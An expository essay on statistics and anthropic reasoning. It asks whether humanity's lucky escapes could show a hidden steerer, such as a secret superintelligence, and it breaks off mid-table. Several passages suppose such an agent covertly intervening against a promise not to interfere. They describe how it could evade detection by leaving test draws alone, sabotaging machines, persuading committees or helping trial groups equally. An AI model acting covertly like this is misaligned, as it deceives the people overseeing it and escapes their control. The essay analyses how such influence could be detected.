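The impression that history contains too many lucky escapes is unreliable, though it leads many people to suspect that something is secretly steering events. According to Country Life, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller, in their 1989 paper "Methods for Studying Coincidences", define a coincidence as a surprising set of events that seem meaningfully related but have no apparent causal connection. They attribute most coincidences to hidden causes, the psychology of memory and perception, the many ways in which a coincidence could have occurred, and the large number of events in the world.

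Even very unlikely events can be expected when enough people have a chance to experience them, which Diaconis and Mosteller call the law of truly large numbers. MathWorld's *Law of Truly Large Numbers* repeats their estimate that if each American has a one-in-a-million chance of an astonishing experience on any given day, there should be close to 100,000 such experiences in the United States each year. *Rare Event Syndrome* discusses a woman who won the New Jersey lottery jackpot twice within four months. Newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is correct for a particular person who buys one ticket in each of two draws. But Diaconis and Mosteller report a calculation that the odds are better than even that *somebody* in the United States will win twice within seven years.

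The number of ways a coincidence could occur has an equally large effect. Hand (2014), in *Math Explains Likely Long Shots, Miracles and Winning the Lottery*, explains that 23 people are enough for a 51% chance that two share a birthday, since 23 people make 253 pairs. If birthdays a day apart also count, 14 people are enough for better than even odds, and if birthdays within a week of each other count, seven are enough. People rarely decide in advance how close a match has to be. Scientific American mentions a woman named Virginia who won more than a million dollars twice in the same Virginia lottery draw in 2012. Her name makes the story more striking, although nobody would have thought to predict it.

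The same thing happens with history. Suppose a historian reads about 10,000 important episodes, each of which had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning out amazingly well by luck. About ten will have done so. The historian writes a book about those ten and leaves out the rest. Multiplying their probabilities gives $10^{-30}$, and readers conclude that chance could not have been responsible.

The Bayes factor is distorted too. Consider a steerer that doubles the chance of amazing luck, to 1 in 500. Each lucky episode is twice as probable with this steerer, so readers who know only the ten in the book calculate a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024, in favour of steering. Somebody who also counts the 9,990 ordinary episodes gets

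$$\left(\frac{0.002}{0.001}\right)^{10}\left(\frac{0.998}{0.999}\right)^{9990}\approx 0.046.$$

The full record is about 22 times less probable with the steerer than without it, because such a steerer should have produced about twenty lucky episodes and there were only ten. If there had been twenty, the record would have been about 48 times more probable with the steerer. These figures are invented, but they show that we can't judge ten astonishing stories as evidence until we know how many episodes the historian searched. The same is true of any list of nuclear near misses.

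A searcher who can also choose whose luck to count has even more freedom. In February 1933 a gunman in Miami fired at Franklin Roosevelt, missed him and fatally wounded the mayor of Chicago. In November 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall thirteen minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. A searcher who decides afterwards what kind of steerer to look for can count either escape as evidence, Roosevelt's for a benevolent steerer or Hitler's for a malicious one.

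People's sense of coincidence is partly reasonable. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001) argue in *Randomness and Coincidences* that it responds to evidence about what produced the events, not to improbability alone. A fair coin is as likely to produce eight heads in a row as any other sequence of eight, but eight heads are better evidence of a trick coin, and people sense this. Diaconis and Mosteller also include hidden causes in their list of explanations for coincidences. When the same six numbers came up in successive draws of the Bulgarian lottery in September 2009, the sports minister ordered an investigation, which was sensible because people do sometimes rig lotteries. But intuition accounts poorly for the number of unremarkable events that nobody noticed.

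Secular Frontier's *Historical fine-tuning*, a blog post from 2010, contains most of these errors. It argues that humanity is balanced between catastrophe, through nuclear war or environmental collapse, and a technological utopia. It claims that this balance would be extremely improbable if history had developed naturally, so something supernatural must be responsible. It then reasons that a single God would have a single purpose, whereas the balance suggests several competing ones, and concludes that rival gods are using us as their playthings. The post is almost certainly a parody of arguments that the laws of physics are too well suited to life to be accidental, since it states that it proceeds "in the spirit of all fine-tuning arguments" and reaches a conclusion that would embarrass people who make them seriously.

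The joke works because a serious argument could take the same form. The author doesn't estimate how often an unsteered civilization would be in a precarious position, which may be normal for one that has just invented powerful technology. The author also infers the gods' love of an exciting game from the same balance that the gods are supposed to explain, which Sober's rule forbids. If history had looked safe, the author could just as easily have inferred a single kindly god.

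### Why the hypothesis might still deserve belief

A claim that nobody can test may still be true. Julius Caesar had either an odd or an even number of hairs on his head when he died. Nobody will ever find out which, but the question makes sense, and the reasonable probability for "odd" is one half, not zero. Laudan and Leplin warn against confusing what a theory means with whether we should believe it. The claim that an agent secretly prevented a war is at least as meaningful as the one about Caesar's hair, since the agent would know whether it had done so. Some versions of the zoo hypothesis raise the same problem, because people would have no way to find the watchers.

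How much a person should believe an untestable claim depends on what else they know. Suppose two people agree that a superintelligence, if one existed throughout those twenty crises, would have had a one in ten chance of secretly preventing every catastrophe, and would otherwise have left events alone. The first thinks there was a 1 in 10,000 chance that one existed, and the second knows that one did. Before looking at the record, the first puts the probability of steering at 1 in 100,000 and the second at 1 in 10. Both then learn that all twenty crises ended safely. The factor of 8.2 raises the first person's probability to about 1 in 12,000 and the second's to about 48%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but the first should ignore the steerer and the second should take it very seriously.

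Knowing that a superintelligence exists also weakens the appeal to simplicity. The second person can suspect steering without supposing that a new kind of thing exists, only that a known one is doing something more. The citizens in Asimov's story were in this position because they already knew the Machines existed. They also couldn't safely set the question aside, as a historian can. A historian who leaves a secret steerer out of an account of the Cold War loses nothing if the ordinary causes explain the events. People who have to decide whether to keep trusting a superintelligence that promised not to interfere need to estimate the probability that it is steering events, even if no record will ever improve on their first estimate.

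## What past statistical searches for a hidden hand found

People have searched data for the influence of a hidden agent or force for about three hundred years. Most were looking for God, and two physicists were looking for an influence from the future. All of them needed a baseline showing what the data would look like without that influence, and anyone looking for a hidden superintelligence would need one too.

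### More boys than girls

John Arbuthnot (1710), in *An Argument for Divine Providence*, listed the christenings in London for each of the 82 years from 1629 to 1710. Boys outnumbered girls every time. Arbuthnot, who was physician to Queen Anne, compared each year to the toss of a coin. If boys and girls are equally likely, boys will come out ahead in a given year with a probability just under one half, since the numbers might also be equal. The probability that this happens 82 times running is therefore less than

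$$\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{82}\approx\frac{1}{4.8\times10^{24}}.$$

John Arbuthnot concluded that "it is Art, not Chance, that governs". He thought that men died more often than women because they faced danger in getting food, so God supplied extra boys to give every woman a husband of suitable age.

Arbuthnot also argued that the excess of boys stayed within narrower limits than chance would allow. He did no calculation for this, and the Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli showed two years later that it was wrong. Bernoulli's letters to the Dutch philosopher Willem 's Gravesande appear in *Correspondence of N. Bernoulli with W. 's Gravesande Regarding Divine Providence*. He took the average ratio over the 82 years, 7,237 boys to 6,763 girls, and imagined 14,000 births a year at those odds. Scaled to 14,000 births, the year with the smallest excess, 1703, had 200 fewer boys than average,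 and the year with the largest, 1661, had 270 more. He calculated odds of at least 303 to 1 that a given year would stay within 200 boys of the average.

The same slightly uneven chance explains why boys outnumbered girls every year. With the numbers of christenings in Arbuthnot's table, it would produce 82 such years in a row over 90% of the time, a result he had calculated to be nearly impossible with an even chance.

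's Gravesande replied that this still left unexplained why boys were more likely than girls, and by a useful amount. God might have acted at individual births or given boys the better chance at the creation, and 's Gravesande thought Arbuthnot meant the second. Bernoulli agreed that boys were more likely in London and said he had never denied that this was an effect of providence. He objected only to the argument from narrow limits.

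Sober, in *Sex Ratio Theory, Ancient and Modern*, argues that Arbuthnot compared answers to two different questions. "Each birth has an even chance" describes how a baby's sex is determined, while "God designed it" describes where that mechanism came from. The christening records refute the even chance, but the alternative is an uneven chance, which could have any origin. Similarly, a long run of heads can show that a coin is weighted without showing that anybody weighted it on purpose.

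Biologists later explained the sex ratio without an agent. Carl Düsing gave the basic argument in 1884. Suppose a generation has 100 males and 200 females, who together have 600 offspring. The average male has six and the average female three, so parents who had mostly sons will have more grandchildren. Natural selection therefore favours the rarer sex until the numbers even out. In 1930 R. A. Fisher added that selection evens out the total resources parents devote to each sex, rather than their numbers. Arbuthnot was right to connect the extra boys with male deaths. More boys than girls die while their parents are still raising them, so the average boy uses less of their resources, and selection favours a small excess of boys at birth.

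This theory also predicts when the ratio should be different. W. D. Hamilton showed in 1967 that if a lone parasitic wasp lays her eggs in a host and her offspring mate with each other there, she should have only enough sons to mate with her daughters. Many insects do have far more females than males. The hypothesis of a designer with unknown aims predicts no particular ratio.

According to Sober, the statistician F. J. Anscombe found that the ratio of boys to girls christened varied too much from year to year to fit any constant chance. From 1659 to 1661 boys made up about 53.5% of christenings, against an average of 51.7%. The historian of statistics Anders Hald pointed out that these years surround the restoration of the monarchy, and that recorded christenings had fallen from about 10,000 a year before 1642 to about 6,000 in the 1650s. Political upheaval probably changed which babies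 reached the registers. The table also has identical figures for 1674 and 1704, presumably because of a copying error. The data therefore do contain traces of intelligent agents, in this case parents, clergy and clerks.

### The lifespans of kings

In an 1872 article for the *Fortnightly Review*, the English scientist Francis Galton avoided having to calculate what chance would produce. He compared people who receive many prayers with people who receive few. Congregations all over Europe regularly asked God to give their sovereigns a long life, so if such prayers work, sovereigns should outlive other rich people. Galton took his figures from a study of men who had lived past 30, covering the years 1758 to 1843 and leaving out deaths by accident or violence. These are some of the groups:

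| Group | Men | Average age at death |
|---|---|---|
| Members of royal houses | 97 | 64.04 |
| Fine arts | 239 | 65.96 |
| English aristocracy | 1,179 | 67.31 |
| Medical profession | 244 | 67.31 |
| Lawyers | 294 | 68.14 |
| Clergy | 945 | 69.49 |
| Gentry | 1,632 | 70.22 |

Royalty had the shortest average lifespan of the eleven groups in Galton's study, and he concluded that public prayers for their long life had no effect. The clergy, who presumably pray more than lawyers or doctors, lived longer than both. Galton attributed this to their easy life in the country, and noted that among men eminent enough for a biographical dictionary, the clergy died slightly younger than lawyers and doctors.

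Galton's conclusion is much too firm, because nobody knows how long kings would live if no one prayed for them. He considered whether royal life is naturally even deadlier and prayer partly makes up for it, but dismissed this as "very questionable." The Spectator suggested in a reply of 3 August 1872 that Europe's Christian sovereigns died early because they all belonged to one family. The sample of 97 men is also small. If ages at death typically vary by about 15 years, their average is uncertain by about a year and a half. Chance could easily explain the two-year gap between royalty and artists. It is a poor explanation for the six-year gap between royalty and gentry, but those groups differed in much more than how many people prayed for them.

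The Spectator also turned Galton's method against him. The early Christians prayed for their faith to spread, and it did, against enormous odds. A believer could count this as evidence for prayer, just as Galton counted the short lives of kings as evidence against it.

Galton's idea of what to measure was better than his data. He saw that he could test whether prayers were answered without knowing how. God might lead a ship's captain to make small changes of course "as it were by mistake", and nobody on board would notice anything strange, but ships carrying missionaries would still arrive safely more often than others. Insurers, who had money at stake, charged by the type of ship and its destination and ignored whether it carried missionaries or traders. Companies that sold annuities would have lost money on devout customers if the devout lived longer, yet they never asked applicants about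 their prayers. These practices are reasonable evidence against any large effect. They would also count against a secret steerer that strongly protected some group insurers could identify, however well it disguised each rescue.

### Prayer in a randomized trial

Researchers can avoid comparing groups as different as kings and country gentlemen by choosing at random who receives prayers. The physicist John Tyndall proposed a similar test in 1872, challenging believers to pray for the patients in one hospital ward and not another. *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer (STEP)* (Benson, Dusek and colleagues, 2006) reported a far more careful test. Researchers randomly divided about 1,800 heart bypass patients at six American hospitals into three groups. Christian prayer groups, who were strangers to the patients, prayed for those in two of the three.

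| What patients heard beforehand | Did the strangers pray? | Patients with complications |
|---|---|---|
| They might or might not receive prayers | Yes | 52% |
| They might or might not receive prayers | No | 51% |
| They would receive prayers | Yes | 59% |

Patients in the first two groups were told the same thing, so the second group shows what would have happened to the first without the strangers' prayers. Chance could easily produce the difference of one percentage point between them.

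The 59% is more surprising. Prayer can't explain it, because the first group received prayers too. Perhaps the news made patients anxious, or the result was a fluke. Shaughnessy, who summarized the trial for family doctors, noted that deaths and readmissions did not differ among the groups. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the 59% and the first group's rate about one time in forty. That is rare enough to reject chance by the usual standard of one in twenty, but few people would take it as evidence that a hostile agent punishes patients for knowing about prayers. Arbuthnot made that kind of inference because he already had an agent in mind.

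The trial could have missed a small benefit. Its results are consistent with the prayers preventing complications in up to four patients in a hundred. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of one percentage point, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, researchers would need about 31,000 patients in each group. The trial also tested only extra prayer, since friends and relatives were free to pray for patients in every group. The American College of Cardiology's *Study of the Therapeutic Effects of Intercessory Prayer* (2010) notes that two earlier studies, with a broader range of heart patients, had reported better outcomes with prayer.

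Dusek, Sherwood and colleagues (2002) had said in advance, in *Study of the therapeutic effects of intercessory prayer (STEP): Study design and research methods*, that the trial was not designed to determine whether God exists or responds to prayer. It could not have done so, for the reason The Spectator gave in objecting to Tyndall's challenge. If God is free, nobody can force God to act by setting a test. Similarly, whether a king grants the next petition he receives does not show whether he is an absolute monarch.

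The magazine was defending God's freedom, but an agent that wanted to stay hidden would have an even better reason not to cooperate, because helping one group more than the other could expose it. If it knew the plan of the trial, it could help both groups equally or neither. The trial is therefore evidence against an agent that noticeably helps people whenever strangers pray for them, but hardly against one that avoids detection.

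### A card draw with known odds

A random draw can also supply the baseline as an exact number. In *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider*, Nielsen and Ninomiya (2007) proposed using a random draw to test their strange theory that the probability of a whole history of the universe depends on everything in it, including its future. Under this theory, histories that contain many Higgs particles, which nobody had yet observed, are improbable. If a machine would make $N$ of them, the probability of the history with the machine is multiplied by roughly $C^N$, where $C$ is less than 1. A machine that would make enormous numbers of them should therefore run into bad luck before anybody can use it.

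Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory involves no agent, but its effects would look like the work of one trying to prevent the production of Higgs particles. They pointed to the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, which Congress cancelled after a quarter of the tunnel was complete. They suggested that the Large Hadron Collider, which CERN was building near Geneva, might also be stopped.

The cancellation is weak evidence, because nobody knows how likely Congress was to cancel the project anyway. Nielsen and Ninomiya therefore wanted CERN to draw a card before starting the new collider. Nearly all the cards would allow unrestricted use and a few would impose restrictions. The chance of drawing a card that closed the collider would be about five in a million. Since the machine cost about 3.3 billion Swiss francs, they put the average loss at about 17,000 francs.

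Nielsen and Ninomiya (2009), in *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!*, worked out what a known probability is worth. Suppose that the best guess for the probability of an ordinary failure is $f_0$, and that the error in its logarithm follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average probability of failure is then

$$\langle f\rangle=f_0\,e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

If the best guess for the probability of a failure is one in a million, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 20 ($\sigma=3$), the average probability is about 90 times larger, or 1 in 11,000. For a theory that made failure certain, an ordinary failure would then give a Bayes factor of about 11,000, while drawing a card with a known probability of one in a million would give a factor of a million. An escape from war that a historian calls a million-to-one chance is weaker evidence for the same reason,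 since the historian may have misjudged the odds.

Even if CERN had drawn the closing card, the theory would probably still have been false. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2008), in *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal*, call it "extremely unlikely to be true". If its probability was one in a million before the draw, drawing a closing card that had a five-in-a-million chance would raise it to about one in six at most. They also remark that only a card magician or a theory like theirs could produce such a draw. A rigged deck is the more likely explanation. If there was one chance in a thousand that somebody had rigged the deck to close the collider, rigging would be a thousand times more probable than the theory after a closing card was drawn.

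The collider did break down in September 2008, soon after it started, but it later produced Higgs particles in large numbers. This is strong evidence against the theory, unless the effect requires a more powerful machine. *Influence from Future, Arguments* (2015) mentions attempts to calculate whether the effects could be hidden well enough for the model to remain viable.

### A steerer that knows about the test

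The draw works only if people settle the odds and the meaning of each card in advance. That way, nobody can choose afterwards which results to count, and observers know the exact baseline $p$ needed for the Bayes factor $q/p$. But a steerer may be able to get what it wants without influencing the draw.

Nielsen and Ninomiya realized that this could happen even without an agent. On their theory, the influence would act through the closing card or an ordinary accident in proportion to how likely each already was. If an ordinary accident had a probability of 1%, it would be 2,000 times as likely to stop the collider as a card with a probability of five in a million, so the draw would almost certainly look normal even if the theory were true.

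Stewart (2007), in *An iterated search for influence from the future*, found that repeating a card draw need not make such an influence easier to detect. He imagined drawing a card each week to decide whether to run the collider that week. In his numerical example, the draws end if the machine has an accident or society has an upheaval, such as a war, each of which would normally happen about once a century. The influence multiplies the probability of a history by 0.9 for each week the collider runs. If half the cards forbid running, his formulas imply that the draws would last about 64 years on average without the influence, but only about 20 weeks with it. However, the influence would shift the expected number of forbidding cards by only a third of a card, while the number drawn would typically vary by about two through chance alone. Even this very strong influence would show up as an early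 accident or war, and people could always say that they had underestimated the risk. Stewart calls this "statistical cosmic censorship".

A steerer that knew about the test could do the same thing deliberately. It could leave the cards alone and cause a fault in a magnet, or persuade a committee to reject the experiment. If it didn't care whether the collider ran, it could let the test go ahead, so a normal result would show very little.

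The steerer has to give up more to avoid detection when a lottery decides something it wants. For example, people might use a fair lottery to choose between two candidates for each of ten important posts, and the steerer might have a favourite each time. If it rigs all ten lotteries, anybody who knows its favourites gets a Bayes factor of 1,024 in favour of steering. If it leaves the lotteries alone, it will lose about five of the posts. It could later ruin the winners it dislikes through illness or scandal, but this could also be detected. Because the lottery picks winners at random, those it favours and those it dislikes should be equally prone to both without interference, apart from chance.

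Observers would still have to check that the lottery was fair. In the American draft lottery of 1969, men with birthdays late in the year received early call-up numbers more often than chance would easily explain. The usual explanation is that officials had not mixed the capsules properly.

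## Whether humanity's survival can count as evidence

Researchers can repeat a card draw or a clinical trial, but humanity's survival is a single result. It may also be the only evidence for a steerer that acts solely to prevent extinction. Some researchers argue that we can learn very little from survival even about the dangers humanity has faced, because only survivors can ask about them. If they are right, we can hardly learn from it whether a hidden protector exists.

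### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) starts from a simple model of a supervolcanic eruption like the one at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. In a given period, an eruption occurs with probability $P$, and if one occurs, humanity survives with probability $Q$. In the paper's example, $P$ is one half and $Q$ is one tenth.

Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. On 500 of them the volcano stays quiet. On the other 500 it erupts, and people survive on only 50. That leaves 550 planets with people, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption is 5.5 times as high as the frequency that the survivors' records show. In general,

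$$P(\text{eruption}\mid\text{survival})=\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

This is never larger than $P$, and the gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody can survive one, no surviving planet has had one, however common they are. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that past frequencies understate the risk of such events, and that for events certain to kill everyone we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because people can gather evidence only where they exist. The catastrophes it hides make up the anthropic shadow.

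Whether a catastrophe falls in the anthropic shadow depends on its date as well as its size. The asteroid that struck 65 million years ago left enough time for people to evolve, but an object 100 kilometres across that hit the Earth within the last million years would have left nobody to find the crater. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) adds that a much smaller asteroid 65 million years ago would also have meant no humans, presumably because the dinosaurs would have survived. The asteroid's size is not evidence of steering, because any humans who look will find an asteroid of the right size in their past, and a different intelligent species would have found some other piece of luck in its own.

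Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already applied similar reasoning to disasters that could destroy a planet or more. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), they argue that our survival does not seem to rule out even a universe in which the typical region is sterilized every 10,000 years, since we would have to be in a region that had escaped. They therefore looked for evidence that this selection effect could not distort. Mercury, for example, could have collapsed into a black hole without killing anybody on Earth, and it has not done so in 4.6 billion years.

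That check doesn't work for *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state. The collapse would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming or observe that it had happened elsewhere. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would last long enough to produce late ones. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated from this, with 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given region at most about once in a billion years.

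Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, studied the combined risk of human extinction from all natural causes. If the yearly risk is a constant $\mu$, the probability of surviving for $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. A species would have about a one in a million chance of lasting that long if its yearly risk were 1 in 14,000, and a one in ten chance if the risk were 1 in 87,000. If the record starts with the first members of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the yearly risk that gives a one in ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

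Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall then asked how badly selection might distort these limits. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop science, so that only long-lived species can study their own past. This makes little difference if a species can develop science by chance at any time. Suppose it typically takes a million years, but species typically die out after a thousand. The rare species that develop science will have done so in about a thousand years, and their historians will find a very short past. A past of 200,000 years is therefore still evidence of low risk, and the limits change by less than a factor of two. The limits fail only if species almost never develop science early, which the researchers find implausible. Some human communities were making advanced tools and artwork more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

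### Thomas's rebuttal

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks that the anthropic shadow is irrelevant to estimating risk. His Supervolcano case extends the volcano model to a long series of generations, with one person in each. An eruption occurs before each generation with probability $P$, and life survives each eruption with probability $Q$. Jack, who belongs to the $n$th generation, knows $Q$ and counts the eruptions so far. Thomas argues that if $n$ is large, Jack should believe that $P$ is close to the frequency he observes.

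The argument has three steps. First, Jack's survival is evidence that eruptions are rare, because life seldom lasts long where they are common. Second, *given* that life has survived, any count of eruptions suggests a higher true rate, for the reason that Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom give. Third, these two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a fair guide to the true rate.

If there have been $k$ eruptions in $n$ generations and none was fatal, the probability of that record is

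$$\binom{n}{k}P^k(1-P)^{n-k}\times Q^k.$$

The first part is the formula for the probability of $k$ heads in $n$ coin tosses. The second part, the chance that all $k$ eruptions spared life, does not depend on $P$. So once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more from his survival about how common they are.

Suppose Jack lives in the eleventh generation, knows that nine eruptions in ten are fatal, and finds one past eruption. He wants to compare an eruption rate of 1 in 11, which matches the record, with a rate of 1 in 2, which seems to follow from the anthropic shadow.

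| | If the rate is 1 in 11 | If the rate is 1 in 2 | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives | 39% | 0.14% | 281 for the lower rate |
| One eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | 3.9 for the higher rate |
| Both | 3.9% | 0.054% | 72 for the lower rate |

Jack would get exactly the same factor of 72 from a coin that landed heads once in eleven throws. If eruptions were far more common than the record suggests, Jack would have been unlikely to exist. Someone who looks only at the middle row ignores this and will conclude that eruptions are that common.

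Some people will object that Jack's case differs from a coin because he could never have seen a fatal eruption. Thomas answers with two intermediate cases. In Barking Dog, Jacob tosses a coin repeatedly to find out how often it lands heads. His dog has a known chance of barking each time it sees heads, but it never barks. Jacob can ignore the dog's silence because he has already counted the heads. The silence corresponds to the absence of fatal eruptions.

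In The Martians, Jill studies the Earth from Mars, where nothing threatens life. She would have existed even if a volcano had killed every human, so no selection effect can hide a fatal eruption from her, and she can treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about the Earth's history that she knows. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should bear on volcanoes. The evidence people have counts the same even if they could not have had any other.

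He also answers a popular fishing analogy. Sarah uses a net with six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches, so she can't infer anything about small fish from her catch. But if she knew that somebody had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, she could infer from the size of the holes that there were no small ones. Similarly, given that Jack exists, he was bound to find no fatal eruption, but his existence is evidence about eruptions.

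Thomas finds the same omission in the other two papers, which treat the existence of observers as background and consider only the remaining evidence. When he includes that existence as evidence, the limits that Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall first calculated need no correction. At 95% confidence, the minimum average time between vacuum decays rises from Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion.

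### What the replies left open

A forum post by Rose (2024), also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, drew several replies to Thomas. The writer Scott Alexander asked whether the argument relies on an unstated premise, the *self-indication assumption*, which is the principle that a person's existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The economist Philip Trammell showed with an example that it doesn't. In his example, the yearly risk of extinction is either 1/2 or 1/10, both are equally likely at first, and the world can last at most two years. Somebody who reaches the second year should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 36%. This result follows from both the self-indication assumption and its main rival, the *self-sampling assumption*, under which people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist.

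Lukas Finnveden replied that the two principles give different answers if there is a second planet, with the self-sampling assumption giving about 38.5% instead of 36%. Trammell traced the difference to a separate puzzle, the doomsday argument, which holds that people should expect humanity to be short-lived because otherwise they would probably have been born later. Finnveden largely accepted this. The difference is also much too small to produce the anthropic shadow, which requires the probability to stay at 50%.

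The anthropic shadow argument works only under a rule that people compare themselves solely with observers at the same stage of their own planet's history. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached this conclusion before Thomas's paper appeared. He objects that nobody can say what counts as the same stage on a planet with a different history, and Trammell knows of no one who has defended such a rule. The rebuttal therefore seems sound unless someone finds a good reason to adopt the rule.

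### A firing squad that misses

If survival can be evidence of low risk, it can also be evidence of protection. The philosopher John Leslie imagines a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. All of them fire and miss. The prisoner has excellent grounds to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. If each marksman misses by accident one time in ten, the probability that all fifty do so is $10^{-50}$, so almost any other explanation is better.

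But this prisoner knows how dangerous his situation was. Suppose instead that he is blindfolded, hears a bang and finds himself unhurt. He doesn't know whether anyone aimed at him or whether the gun was loaded, so he should mostly conclude that he was never in much danger. Humanity's position is usually closer to that of the blindfolded prisoner.

This table compares three hypotheses about some period of history: the risk of extinction was low, it was high and nobody was guarding us, or it was high and a hidden steerer was guarding us. Its starting probabilities and survival chances are invented.

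| Hypothesis | Probability at first | Chance of survival | Probability after survival | Probability after proof of high risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 60% | 95% | 95.1% | 0% |
| High risk, unguarded | 39% | 5% | 3.3% | 66% |
| High risk, guarded | 1% | 100% | 1.7% | 34% |

Survival raises the probability of a guardian only from 1% to about 1.7%, even though a guardian would make survival certain. Nearly all the probability goes to the low-risk hypothesis, which was far more probable to begin with and made survival almost as likely.

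Now suppose that people later prove the risk was high, perhaps by examining the weapons and the procedures for using them. That rules out the low-risk hypothesis. Because a guarded world was 20 times as likely to survive as an unguarded one, the probability of a guardian rises to about 34%. This calculation assumes that the proof doesn't depend on how things turned out and was equally likely to come to light with or without a guardian. Learning how dangerous history was can therefore raise the probability of a steerer more than survival itself did. If that probability started at one in a million, however, it would reach only about 1 in 20,000.

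For natural dangers, independent evidence suggests that the risk was low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall compared their limits with the extinction rates of other mammals, because those rates hardly affect whether humans are around to study them. The highest estimate they cite for a typical mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years, which gives a species about a 70% chance of lasting 200,000 years. So even if a guardian would have made our survival certain, that survival favors the guardian hypothesis by a Bayes factor of only about 1.4. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years, so our record is not remarkable even among our relatives. This evidence does not cover dangers that people created recently, such as nuclear weapons.

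Someone who treats survival as given leaves the survival chances out of the calculation, so the three hypotheses stay at 60%, 39% and 1%. Proof of high risk then rules out the first hypothesis and raises the probability of a guardian to 1 in 40, or 2.5%. In this example, the probability of a guardian is therefore either 2.5% or 34%, depending on one's position in the dispute over the anthropic shadow.

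Survival is a given when an observer looks only at survivors. Thomas describes a researcher, David, who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are no evidence about the diet, because he would have found ten centenarians however unhealthy it was. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached a hundred, their survival would be strong evidence that the diet was healthy. An extraterrestrial who visited only planets with living civilizations would be in David's first situation and could learn nothing about guardians from our survival.

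Crisford argues that people can count their own survival as evidence. Suppose you must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You survive the first round and must play again, with either the same gun or the other one. If your survival were no evidence of which gun you had, you might as well switch. But a player who keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who switches has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because he must face the dangerous gun once. Anyone who has to act on the answer should therefore count survival as evidence. Jonas Moss, who had argued that survivors must treat their survival as certain, later withdrew his objection.

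### How many failures are too many?

When the Large Hadron Collider broke down in September 2008, some people proposed an anthropic explanation. If the machine would have destroyed the Earth, they reasoned, survivors could only see it fail. Their argument raises the question of how many failures would make the danger believable.

Thirteen failures may seem enough to make a deadly collider about as probable as a safe one. Suppose the odds against a deadly collider are a billion to one, and a safe collider fails one time in five. Survivors of a deadly collider always see failures, so each failure seems to multiply the odds of danger by five. Thirteen failures would then multiply them by $5^{13}$, or about 1.2 billion.

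This repeats the mistake that Thomas describes. If the collider is deadly, people will survive thirteen attempts only if it fails every time, which has a probability of one in 1.2 billion. Their survival is therefore evidence against a deadly collider, and it exactly cancels the evidence that the failures seemed to provide for one. The magnets are no more likely to break if the collisions would be fatal, so thirteen failures leave the odds at a billion to one against a deadly collider, and only someone who treats survival as given would reach even odds.

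Thirteen failures in a row would still need to be explained by something that makes failure more likely. There might be one chance in a hundred of a hidden design flaw, one in 100,000 of sabotage, and one in a billion of a superintelligence that doesn't want the machine to run. If each would make failure certain, thirteen failures nearly rule out bad luck but don't help distinguish between the three causes, which all make the failures equally likely. The design flaw ends up with a probability of about 99.9% and the superintelligence with about one in ten million, a hundred times its initial probability.

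How the collider fails could help investigators tell a design flaw from an agent's interference. A single flaw should tend to cause the same fault each time. If the collider ran perfectly at low energies but broke in a new way whenever anybody tried to raise them, a flaw would look less likely and an agent more likely, though human saboteurs could produce the same pattern. In 2008 engineers traced the breakdown to a faulty electrical connection between two magnets, and the collider worked after they repaired it.

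Anthropic selection affects which events survivors can remember, but it doesn't prevent those events, whereas a protector would make them less likely. Someone hoping to exploit selection might keep a deadly collider ready and switch it on only after a terrorist attack, so that no survivor would remember one. If an attack occurred in one of ten possible histories, the collider would kill everyone in that history and help nobody in the other nine.

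### Telling selection from steering

Selection effects can hide a disaster from the record only if it left no one to record it. They therefore cannot explain the absence of disasters that would have left many survivors. A protector might well have prevented those too, so they are the best place to look for evidence of one.

Suppose some disaster has a 10% chance of striking in a history without a protector. For each of four worlds, the table gives the share of surviving histories in which historians would find the disaster. The figure for the world without a protector comes from the formula of Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom.

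| Chance that humanity survives the disaster | No protector | Protector prevents every such disaster | Protector prevents only the fatal ones | Protector lets it strike but saves some people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
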